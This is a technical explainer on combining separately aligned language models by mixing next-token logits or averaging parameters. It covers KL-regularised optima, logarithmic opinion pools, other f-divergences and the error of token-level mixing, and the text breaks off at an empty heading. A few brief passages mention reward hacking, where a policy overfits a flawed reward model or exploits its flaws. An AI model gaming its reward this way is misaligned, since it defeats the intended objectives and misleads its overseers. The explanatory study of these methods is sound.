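# Combining Separately Aligned Language Models by Mixing Their Logits or Averaging Their Parameters

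## What is being combined, and what are the two ways of doing it?

Alignment is further training meant to make a language model's answers match what people want. Most alignment methods train toward a single measure of quality, but people want several things from an assistant and disagree about how much each should count. One solution is to align a separate model for each objective, then combine the models in whatever proportions a user or designer chooses. Logit mixing runs all the models together and blends their predictions for the next piece of text at each step. Parameter averaging blends the models' parameters, the numbers they learned in training, into one new model, which then runs alone.

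### Language models as policies

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks one that marks the end of the response.

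The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, written π. Alignment training usually scores whole responses, but models generate them one token at a time, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in combining policies.

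### Training toward a reward

A model trained only on web text just continues text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The result is the reference model, π_ref, and every separately aligned policy below starts from it.

The next step needs a measure of quality. Comparing good answers takes less work than writing them, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Developers usually assume that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A response whose reward is higher by 1 then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an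 88% chance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training aims for.

Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how much it can increase the reward.

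Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, explain that too large a β leaves the model barely aligned, while too small a β leads to reward hacking, in which the policy overfits the reward and loses coherence or drifts off topic. They cite earlier summarisation experiments in which human ratings rose and then fell as policies moved away from the reference model. Part of the reason is that a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, which typically came from the reference model.

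Two algorithms for this training recur in research on combining models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and takes several small steps that make the better ones more likely before sampling again. It limits each round of changes by giving no credit for moving a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, for example 20% up or down. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It uses a formula that ties each reward to its optimal policy to fit the policy directly to people's choices as a classification problem. Newer algorithms have kept the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes it as a key ingredient of training with GRPO, a simpler relative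 of PPO.

### Several objectives and their coefficients

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of competing objectives. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate data for each. Some workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. Others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. An example in *Safe RLHF* (2023) shows why. When a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

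The evidence is mixed on whether a single reward model can be trained well on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) trained 54 reward models on one or both kinds of data and found that the jointly trained models often did worse than the specialists. On one set of hand-written trick questions, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the harmlessness models chose correctly 65% of the time, while the helpfulness models and the joint models were both correct only 21% of the time. But these were small models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues, whose models ran to 52 billion parameters, found that larger reward models got better at both objectives and became less sensitive to the proportions of the data. Interference may therefore be largely a problem of small models.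 A more lasting objection to joint training is that it fixes the balance between the two objectives before anyone has used the model.

To make the balance adjustable, it has to appear as an explicit quantity. The weighted reward is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by a coefficient:

r_w(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + … + w_n r_n(x, y)

The coefficients are usually zero or positive and add up to 1. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. A full answer might score 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a refusal might score 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. With coefficients of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the full answer gets a combined score of 1.8 and the refusal gets 0.6. Swapping the coefficients gives the full answer 0.2 and the refusal 1.4, and the refusal scores higher whenever the coefficient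 on helpfulness is below 0.5.

A coefficient can express a user's taste, the importance of an objective to a designer, or confidence in a principle. In *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), it expresses taste, since some people like short, plain answers and others like thorough, polite ones. The use of coefficients for confidence has a parallel in moral philosophy. One proposal for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right is to score an action under each theory, multiply each score by their confidence in that theory, and add up the results. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applied this approach to training artificial agents. The mathematics is the same for all three meanings, and in each case extreme scores can overwhelm small coefficients. According to *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), a theory that someone barely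 believes can still determine the choice if its scores are extreme enough. Similarly, a reward model whose scores range very widely can dominate the others even with a small coefficient.

### Why not simply retrain?

The direct way to get a policy for a given set of coefficients is to train a new one on the weighted reward. Research papers call this retraining approach MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning) or, with human feedback, MORLHF. It works, but each run produces a policy for only one balance of rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *Rewarded soups* that small changes in preference can change the solution a great deal, so covering everyone's preferences would require training a separate network for each point on a fine grid of coefficients.

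If the weights on the objectives vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 different balances, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001, but training one policy per objective takes only two, three or five runs. Jang and colleagues gave users a choice between two opposite styles, such as concise or detailed, on each of three dimensions, which made eight possible combinations from six policies. With ten dimensions there would be 1,024 combinations from only 20 policies. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that developers can list their objectives, often fewer than five, while nobody can list all the preferences that users might have.

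To judge whether a method that needs less computation than retraining is good enough, one can plot each policy as a point, with its average helpfulness on one axis and its average harmlessness on the other. The Pareto front is the set of points where neither score can rise without the other falling. Retraining with different coefficients gives a series of points that approximate this front. A combining method also gives a series of points, without further training, and is judged by how close they come to the retrained points or whether they pass them. Rame and colleagues caution that the true front of a real model is unknown, because better data or better training could always push it outward. They therefore compare methods under the same training procedure, and their results do not show the best that any procedure could achieve.

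### Mixing logits and averaging parameters

Logit mixing leaves the separately aligned models unchanged. At each step, every model reads the prompt and the text so far and computes its logits. The software multiplies each model's logits by that model's coefficient, adds the results token by token, and applies softmax to the totals. It then picks one token and adds it to the text that all the models continue from. Suppose the response could open with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpful model gives these logits of 3 and 1, and the harmless model gives them 0 and 4. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the mixed logits are 1.5 and 2.5, and "Sorry" gets a probability of 73%. If the coefficients change to 0.7 for the helpful model and 0.3 for the harmless one, the mixed logits become 2.1 and 1.9, and "Sure" leads with 55%. The models need a common vocabulary, because the software has to add logits for the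 same tokens, but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined models of 13 billion parameters with one of 7 billion. The drawback is that every model has to run for every token.

Parameter averaging combines the models before they generate any text. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a typical language model. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the full lists of parameters of two aligned models, the combined model has parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, computed position by position. The result is an ordinary network that takes no more compute to run than either of its sources. The models must share an architecture, and in practice they must also have started from the same trained network. Even then, it is not obvious that averaging should work, because a network's logits are not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging the parameters therefore does not in general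 average the logits, and a careless average could produce nonsense. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, built on an earlier observation that models fine-tuned from a common start tend to end up in the same low-error region, where parameters between theirs also work well.

### How the methods developed

Wortsman and colleagues named parameter averaging "model soup" in March 2022. They combined 72 versions of the image model CLIP, all fine-tuned for the same image classification task. The best single model reached 80.4% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. A plain average of all 72 reached 80.0%, and an average that included only models that improved it reached 81.0%. Averaging the models' logits instead gave 81.2%, but required running every model. Both methods were thus already in use, though only to improve accuracy on a single task.

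Rewarded soups, in June 2023, averaged the parameters of models trained on different rewards, so that the coefficients control the trade-off between those rewards. Personalized soups, in October 2023, based the coefficients on individual users' stated preferences. Decoding-time realignment, in February 2024, instead mixed the logits of a reference model and a single aligned model to adjust the strength of the alignment. In June 2024, multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, extended logit mixing to several models, each aligned to one objective. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines model merging and guided decoding in one method.

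Developers of large models also combine specialists, but usually to make one fixed model with many skills, which leaves the user no coefficients to set. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, gives Cohere's Command A as an example of a model made by merging the parameters of specialised ones. In several more recent cases, a single student model instead learned from many specialist teachers. Kimi K3 had nine teachers, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

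## When does mixing policies give exactly the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards?

Retraining on the weighted reward aims to find the policy that best trades off that reward against the KL penalty. Under idealised conditions, multiplying the probabilities of the separately aligned policies, each raised to the power of its coefficient, gives the same policy without further training. The proof also gives a way to measure the loss when the conditions fail.

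### Deriving the pooled policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. For one reward r_i, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty is

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i

Z_i is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it is under the reference model.

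To see that this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r_i(y) = β log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_i

Putting this expression into the training objective gives, for any policy π at all,

E[r_i(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_i − β KL(π‖π_i)

The term β log Z_i does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_i.

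The same formula holds for the weighted reward. Its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + w_n r_n(y))/β). Replacing each r_i by its expression in terms of π_i turns exp(w_i r_i(y)/β) into (π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) raised to the power w_i, times a constant that is the same for every response. Normalising removes the constants, which leaves

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − w₁ − … − w_n) · π₁(y)^(w₁) · … · π_n(y)^(w_n)

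where ∝ means "equal after dividing by the total". Liu and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix to their paper on decoding-time realignment, and Shi and colleagues reach the same rule as a special case of a more general one. The rewards themselves have disappeared from the formula, so nobody needs the reward models in order to combine the policies.

If the coefficients add up to 1, the exponent on the reference model is zero, so it drops out too, leaving the pooled policy, which is the normalised product of the aligned policies. Otherwise, the reference model has to stay in the formula, because each aligned policy contains one copy of it and the product alone would contain the wrong number of copies.

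The algebra also allows negative coefficients. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train one policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that favours responses failing on any of them. They divide by the negative policy's probabilities raised to a power γ, which gives that policy a coefficient of −γ. They require the positive coefficients to add up to 1 + γ, so all the coefficients still sum to 1 and the reference model cancels.

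### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. The reward r₁ is highest for B, and r₂ is highest for C. The table lists exponentiated rewards because the formula uses them in that form. The last two columns show the policies combined with coefficients of 0.5 each.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r₁) | exp(r₂) | π₁ | π₂ | Pooled policy | Arithmetic mean |
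|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.294 | 0.228 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.115 | 0.353 | 0.373 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.353 | 0.399 |

Direct optimisation starts from the weighted reward, half of r₁ plus half of r₂. Its exponential is the square root of the product of the two reward columns, which gives 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying these values by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and dividing by their total of 1.7 gives 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353.

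Pooling uses only the columns for π₁ and π₂. The square roots of the products of their entries in each row are 0.225, 0.270 and 0.270. These add up to 0.765, and dividing each by that total again gives 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353.

The arithmetic mean of the two policies puts less probability than the pooled policy on A, the reference model's most probable response, and more on C. On the penalised objective for the weighted reward, the pooled policy scores 0.531, the arithmetic mean 0.519 and the unaligned reference model 0.428. The arithmetic mean's improvement over the reference model is therefore about 11% smaller than the pooled policy's.

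With coefficients of 1 each, the target is the sum of the two rewards, and the optimal probabilities are 0.143, 0.343 and 0.514. Multiplying π₁ by π₂ without dividing by π_ref would instead give 0.258, 0.371 and 0.371, because this counts the reference model's preference for A twice.

### A logarithmic opinion pool

Statisticians used this kind of product to merge experts' forecasts long before anyone applied it to language models. They call it a logarithmic opinion pool. For two outcomes, it averages the experts' log odds, whereas the more familiar linear pool averages their probabilities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert assigns an outcome a probability of 0.001 and another assigns it 0.5. With equal coefficients, the logarithmic pool gives about 0.03 and the linear pool gives about 0.25.

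The pool is also the best compromise in a precise sense. Suppose the coefficients add up to 1, and write c for the total that the product of the policies is divided by when it is normalised (0.765 in the example above). Then for any policy π,

w₁ KL(π‖π₁) + … + w_n KL(π‖π_n) = KL(π‖π_w) − log c

This follows from writing out the logarithms on the left and collecting the log π_i terms, which sum to log π_w + log c. Since c does not depend on π, the left-hand side is smallest when π is the pooled policy. In the example, the average divergence from the two specialists is 0.268 for the pooled policy and 0.280 for the arithmetic mean.

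The arithmetic mean, rather than the geometric mean, is optimal if the arguments of the KL divergence are swapped. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states that the logarithmic pool minimises the average of KL(π‖π_i), and the linear pool minimises the average of KL(π_i‖π). KL(π‖π_i) heavily penalises the combined policy π for producing responses that a specialist π_i would almost never produce, while KL(π_i‖π) penalises it for leaving out responses that π_i would often produce. Products therefore tend to concentrate on responses that all the policies are reasonably likely to produce, and mixtures tend to keep the responses that each policy produces most often. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) likewise describes products as more concentrated than mixtures and often closer to having a single peak.

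Pooling lets any one policy nearly rule out an answer by giving it a very low probability. If a harmless policy gives a dangerous answer a probability of 0.001 and a helpful policy gives it 0.5, pooling keeps the answer rare, while averaging the probabilities would produce it about a quarter of the time. A policy that wrongly treats a harmless request as dangerous can suppress a useful reply in the same way.

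*Information from coincidences* (2026) notes that logarithmic pooling is "externally Bayesian": updating every expert on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and updating afterwards. The formula for the optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. So if a developer adds one more reward, say for correct spelling, to every objective, the ideal result is the same whether each specialist learns it before pooling or the pooled policy learns it afterwards.

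### What the proof assumes

The derivation requires all the policies to share a reference model. If they do not, the product contains each policy's reference model raised to that policy's coefficient, so it is the optimum for the weighted reward with the KL penalty measured from the logarithmic pool of the reference models. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies this objective and finds that penalising a policy for its divergence from several reference models amounts to penalising it for its divergence from their logarithmic pool. The changed penalty may be acceptable if the reference models are similar, but if one of them is poor, its flaws enter the result in proportion to its coefficient.

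The policies must also be trained with the same β. Training with a smaller β is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a larger number, so it changes how much weight the policy's coefficient gives to that reward. The target must also be a weighted sum. If a user wants the most helpful answer among those above a fixed level of harmlessness, there may be no coefficients that produce it.

Each policy has to be the true optimum for its own reward. Training may not reach that optimum, because it stops early, samples a limited number of responses and may get stuck. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM* that reinforcement learning in practice may also use no KL penalty, in which case the formula for π_i does not apply.

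The optimum in the derivation is the best of all possible probability distributions. Liu and colleagues stress this point because a real training run searches only over the parameters of one network. This limit affects both the separate policies and the retrained policy used for comparison, so a retrained network and a pooled policy can each miss the ideal optimum, possibly in different directions.

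Finally, the formula uses the probabilities of whole responses, so normalising the product requires summing it over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. Practical methods mix the next-token probabilities instead, which generally gives a different distribution.

If every condition holds except perfect training, a weaker version of the result still applies. Any policy π_i is exactly optimal for the reward β log(π_i/π_ref), whatever reward its developers had in mind. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore describe the pooled policy as optimal for the weighted sum of the rewards that the policies actually represent. Pooling adds no error of its own, but it preserves the errors in each policy.

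### The cost of imperfect training

Applied to the weighted reward, the identity used in the derivation also implies that a policy π falls short of the best possible value of the penalised objective by exactly β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the optimal policy. A bound on this divergence therefore bounds the loss from imperfect training.

Let p_i be the true optimum for reward r_i, and let π_i be the policy that training produced. Suppose that log π_i(y) is within L of log p_i(y) for every policy and every response. If the coefficients are positive and sum to 1, the log of the unnormalised product is also off by at most L, because its error is a weighted average of the separate errors. Normalising adds at most another L. The pooled policy's log-probabilities are therefore within 2L of those of the optimum for the weighted sum, so the divergence is at most 2L and the loss is at most 2βL.

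Hamidieh and colleagues prove an equivalent bound in terms of errors in the reward, and a second bound that translates to βL²/2. The second bound is smaller whenever L is below 4. For L = 0.1, which allows each probability to be wrong by about 10%, the two bounds are 0.2β and 0.005β.

In the example with three responses, suppose training had produced π₁ = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) instead of (0.263, 0.632, 0.105). The largest error in a log-probability is 0.131. Pooling this policy with the correct π₂ gives (0.313, 0.343, 0.343), and the loss is about 0.0009. The linear bound on the loss is 0.262 and the quadratic bound is 0.0086, both well above the actual loss.

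Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues gives a looser answer to the same question. It assumes that the divergences KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i) are at most C, and bounds the loss by 2βe^C L. (They divide the objective by β, so β does not appear in their statement.) Since e^C is at least 1, this bound is never better than 2βL, which needs no assumption about C. Shi and colleagues argue that C is a small constant because training keeps policies close to the reference model. But C limits divergences over whole responses, and a value of just 5 would multiply the bound by about 148.

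A more serious problem is that L itself can be large. Errors in the tokens' log-probabilities add up along the response. If a policy is off by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, the error after 500 tokens is 5, and the policy's probability for that response is wrong by a factor of about 148. The loss could then be as much as 10β. L is also the largest error over all possible responses, including those the policy never generated in training, whose probabilities training therefore had no chance to correct.

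For typical responses, the loss is smaller. Hamidieh and colleagues show that, when the errors are small, the divergence from the optimum is about half the variance of the combined log-probability error across the pooled policy's responses. An error shared by all responses to a prompt therefore does not add to the loss. If the combined errors at different tokens were independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, their variance over 500 tokens would be 0.05 and the loss only about 0.025β. The exception is a response that the pooled policy rarely produces but that has a very large error, such as one that exploits a flaw in a reward model, and a sample of ordinary responses would not reveal it.

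Hamidieh and colleagues also compared combined policies with policies trained directly on the combined reward. They used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and mixed the policies token by token, so their results reflect both the token-level approximation and imperfect training. When they trained the policies with PPO on reward models, the combined policy achieved between 78% and 108% of the directly trained policy's gain in reward. In all 11 cases, the combined policy was closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model was.

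The results were weaker for policies trained with DPO on simple rule-based rewards, such as vocabulary diversity. After the researchers adjusted the strength of the combination, the combined policy's reward was close to the retrained policy's, but the combined policy was closer than the reference model to the retrained policy itself in only 13 of 32 cases. With GRPO and the same kind of rewards, it was closer in all 32. So a similar reward is poor evidence that the combined policy is the same as the retrained one.

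Exact mixing assumes that each policy is the optimum for its original reward at the stated β. Policies trained with GRPO or DPO do not meet this assumption because both methods discard the scale of the reward. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and DPO records only which of two responses won. As a result, the combination stayed too close to the reference model until the researchers strengthened it.

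### Penalties other than KL

KL is one of a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each penalty is the average of f(u) over the reference model's responses, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extended DPO to several other f-divergences, partly to keep the trained model's responses more diverse.

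The derivation carries over with the slope of f, written f′, in place of the logarithm. At the optimum for a reward r_i, the reward equals β f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Adding up the rewards therefore means adding up these slopes:

f′(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) = w₁ f′(π₁(y)/π_ref(y)) + … + w_n f′(π_n(y)/π_ref(y)) − Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π_w gives a different rule for combining the policies under each penalty. Shi and colleagues derive four of these rules, shown here for coefficients that add up to 1.

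| Penalty | f′(u) | Optimum for the weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL | log u + 1 | e^(−Z) · Π π_i^(w_i) |
| Forward KL | −1/u | π_ref / (Z + Σ w_i π_ref/π_i) |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | π_ref / (e^Z · Π (1 + π_ref/π_i)^(w_i) − 1) |
| α-divergence | (1 − u^(−α))/α | π_ref / (αZ + Σ w_i (π_ref/π_i)^α)^(1/α) |

Forward KL is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π_ref‖π). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. The α-divergence approaches the usual KL divergence as α goes to 0 and equals forward KL at α = 1.

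With the usual KL penalty, Z rescales every probability by the same factor, so one can ignore it and normalise at the end. With the other penalties, Z changes the relative probabilities of responses. Shi and colleagues leave it out of their practical decoding rule because computing it would again mean going through every response. For forward KL, the rule becomes a harmonic mean of the policies.

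The omission can reverse the ranking of A, B and C. With the rewards and reference model from the example above but a forward KL penalty, the exact optimum for equal coefficients gives them probabilities of 0.306, 0.319 and 0.374. The harmonic mean of the two forward-KL policies gives 0.372, 0.328 and 0.300.

Shi and colleagues justify the simpler rule by changing the problem. They look for a single response rather than a distribution to sample from. This response must be the most likely one under the reference model among all those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that the response with the highest score under their rule solves this problem for some threshold. The user does not choose that threshold, so the result guarantees only that no other response is both more likely under the reference model and at least as high in weighted reward. In the example, the rule picks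 A, which has the lowest weighted reward of the three but qualifies because it is the most likely under the reference model.

### Why some penalties make recovery impossible

For all four penalties in the table, the slope f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u goes to zero, a property Shi and colleagues call a barrier. As a response's probability nears zero, reducing it further therefore increases the penalty faster than any finite reward could offset, so the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. That probability depends on the reward, so one can work backwards from the policy to the reward.

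Shi and colleagues say the barrier is necessary for combining policies in this way, and sufficient if f is also smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity is a stronger condition than the proof needs, and the usual KL penalty does not satisfy it over all positive ratios, because the curvature of u log u approaches zero as u grows. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) states the conditions for the formula more exactly: the reference model must give every response a positive probability, f′ must be invertible, and f′ must be undefined at zero.

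Total variation, with f(u) = |u − 1|/2, and chi-squared, with f(u) = (u − 1)², have no barrier. Their slopes at zero are finite, so a large enough difference in reward pushes a response's probability to exactly zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general formula, which assigns zero probability to every response whose reward is below a cutoff. Two responses below the cutoff therefore can't be distinguished by their probabilities, even if one has a much higher reward.

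With a chi-squared penalty, the weighted arithmetic mean of the policies is exactly optimal as long as every response keeps a nonzero probability. The penalty's derivative is linear in the probabilities, so adding derivatives amounts to adding probabilities. The mean can stop being optimal when the rewards are large relative to β, because some responses may then get zero probability.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four responses, A, B, C and D, and at first no penalty. The reward r₁ scores A at 1 and B at −1, and r₂ does the opposite. Both rewards give 0.5 to the same one of C and D, and 0 to the other. The best policy for r₁ always answers A, and the best policy for r₂ always answers B. With equal coefficients, A and B both average 0, so the best answer is whichever of C and D scores 0.5.

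The two aligned policies are the same whether C or D is the good compromise, so any method that uses only these policies and the reference model must produce the same output in both cases. In at least one case, it gives the better response a probability of at most one half and achieves a reward of at most 0.25, compared with the optimum of 0.5. This limit applies to both parameter averaging and logit mixing.

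The same thing happens with a weak enough chi-squared or total variation penalty, neither of which has a barrier. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.25, a chi-squared penalty with β of 1/16 or less, or a total variation penalty with β of 1/2 or less, produces exactly the same policies as no penalty. Theorem 3 of Shi and colleagues generalises the example to any penalty without a barrier and any method of combining policies. There are always rewards for which the method falls short of another policy by any amount one chooses, because the rewards can be arbitrarily large.

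With the usual KL penalty and β = 1/16, the policy for r₁ still answers A almost every time. But both it and the policy for r₂ give the good compromise a probability of about 0.0003 and the bad one about 0.0000001. Pooling the two policies cancels their disagreement over A and B and gives the good compromise a probability of 99.9%. This result depends entirely on the ratio between two very small probabilities, for responses that neither policy would normally produce, and a real model has few chances to learn such ratios accurately during training.

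## What changes when the mixing is done one token at a time?

Under the pooled policy, it is easy to compare two complete responses but hard to sample one. The comparison takes the product of the policies' probabilities for each response, with each probability raised to its policy's coefficient, and the unknown normaliser cancels in the ratio of the two products. Sampling one token at a time requires the pooled policy's probability for the first token, which is the sum of its probabilities for every response that begins with that token. Logit mixing avoids this sum by combining only the policies' next-token logits at each step, which gives a different distribution over responses.

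### The multi-objective decoding algorithm

The algorithm of Shi and colleagues mixes the models' logits and chooses tokens greedily. At each step, it appends the token with the highest mixed logit, until it picks the end marker or reaches a length limit.

Mixing next-token logits is a special case of a rule that scores each candidate token by the probability of the whole text up to and including it. With the usual KL penalty, the earlier text contributes the same factor to every candidate, so only the next-token logits matter. With other penalties, the earlier text affects the choice. Under forward KL, the score is a harmonic mean, which the smallest probabilities dominate. If one policy gave the text so far a probability of 0.001 and another gave it 0.1, the first policy gets 100 times as much weight in choosing the next token when their coefficients are equal. Shi and colleagues' code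 uses the usual KL rule for the Jensen–Shannon penalty to avoid numerical problems.

The algorithm also allows beam search, which keeps the K best partial responses at each step instead of one. It extends each of them with every possible token and scores the results to choose the next K. It sets finished responses aside and returns the one with the highest score. Shi and colleagues used the greedy method (K = 1) in their experiments.

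Liu and colleagues instead sample each token from the softmax of the mixed logits. This defines a probability distribution over whole responses, which we can compare with the pooled policy.

### The look-ahead factor

Write h for the text so far, v for a candidate next token and s for a possible rest of the response. A policy's probability for the whole response is its probability for h, times its probability for v after h, times its probability for s after both. The part for h is the same for every candidate v and cancels. Summing over all possible endings s gives the pooled policy's true next-token probability:

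π_w(v|h) ∝ π₁(v|h)^(w₁) · … · π_n(v|h)^(w_n) · F(hv)

F(hv) = Σ_s π₁(s|hv)^(w₁) · … · π_n(s|hv)^(w_n)

Logit mixing keeps the product of next-token probabilities and drops F, the look-ahead factor. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) derives the same kind of factor for a related product and calls it a "continuation normalizer". It also drops the factor, because computing it would mean summing over all complete answers.

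If the coefficients are positive and add up to 1, F is at most 1. This is because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same coefficients, and the arithmetic mean of the policies' probabilities adds up to 1 over all endings. F equals 1 only when the policies agree completely about the rest of the response, and it shrinks as they disagree more. More exactly, −log F is the smallest average KL divergence from the policies that any distribution over endings can achieve. With a negative coefficient, F can exceed 1.

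Suppose two policies write responses of two tokens, first a or b and then c or d. Both give a and b a probability of 0.5 each. After a, the first policy gives c and d probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After b, both policies give c and d a probability of 0.5 each. Each policy has a mixing coefficient of 0.5.

| Response | π₁ | π₂ | Square root of product | Pooled policy | Logit mixing |
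|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| b d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The look-ahead factor is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 after token "a" and 1 after token "b". The pooled policy therefore starts with "a" 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% for logit mixing.

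If the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, logit mixing reproduces the reference model exactly. Yet responses that start with *b* have a weighted reward 0.51β higher than those that start with *a*, because each response that starts with *a* suits only one of the two policies. Logit mixing scores only 0.032β lower than the pooled policy on the penalised objective, but that is the pooled policy's entire improvement over the reference model.

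The factor F could matter when a helpful policy would answer a request and a harmless policy would refuse it. In the earlier example with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, mixing gave "Sure" a probability of 55% and "Sorry" 45%. Both policies would probably continue with a refusal after "Sorry", but after "Sure" one might give instructions while the other backs away from them. If F were 0.9 after "Sorry" and 0.5 after "Sure", the pooled policy would open with "Sure" only 40% of the time.

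Small disagreements also compound over a long response. If each token after an opening contributes a factor of 0.99, then F over 500 tokens is about 0.0066. The probability of this opening, relative to one that leads to no disagreement, is therefore about 150 times lower under the pooled policy than under logit mixing.

### When logit mixing is exact

The two distributions coincide when, at every step, F is the same for all candidate tokens. This is true if responses are one token long, or if each policy's next-token probabilities do not depend on earlier tokens. Even a very small F causes no error if it is equally small for every candidate. A constant difference in style between two policies may therefore cause little error, but an opening that commits the response to a disputed course of action can cause a lot.

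*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) reaches the same condition for a single model. Raising a model's probabilities for whole responses to a power makes likely responses more or less dominant. Temperature sampling approximates this one token at a time by dividing the logits by a constant. The paper shows that the approximation is exact when the correction for the rest of the response is the same for every candidate token, and close when it varies little.

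The end marker usually has a different look-ahead factor from the other candidate tokens. Its factor is 1 because nothing follows it, while any token that continues the response leaves room for the models to disagree later, which can lower that token's factor. Logit mixing therefore tends to end responses later than the pooled policy would.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

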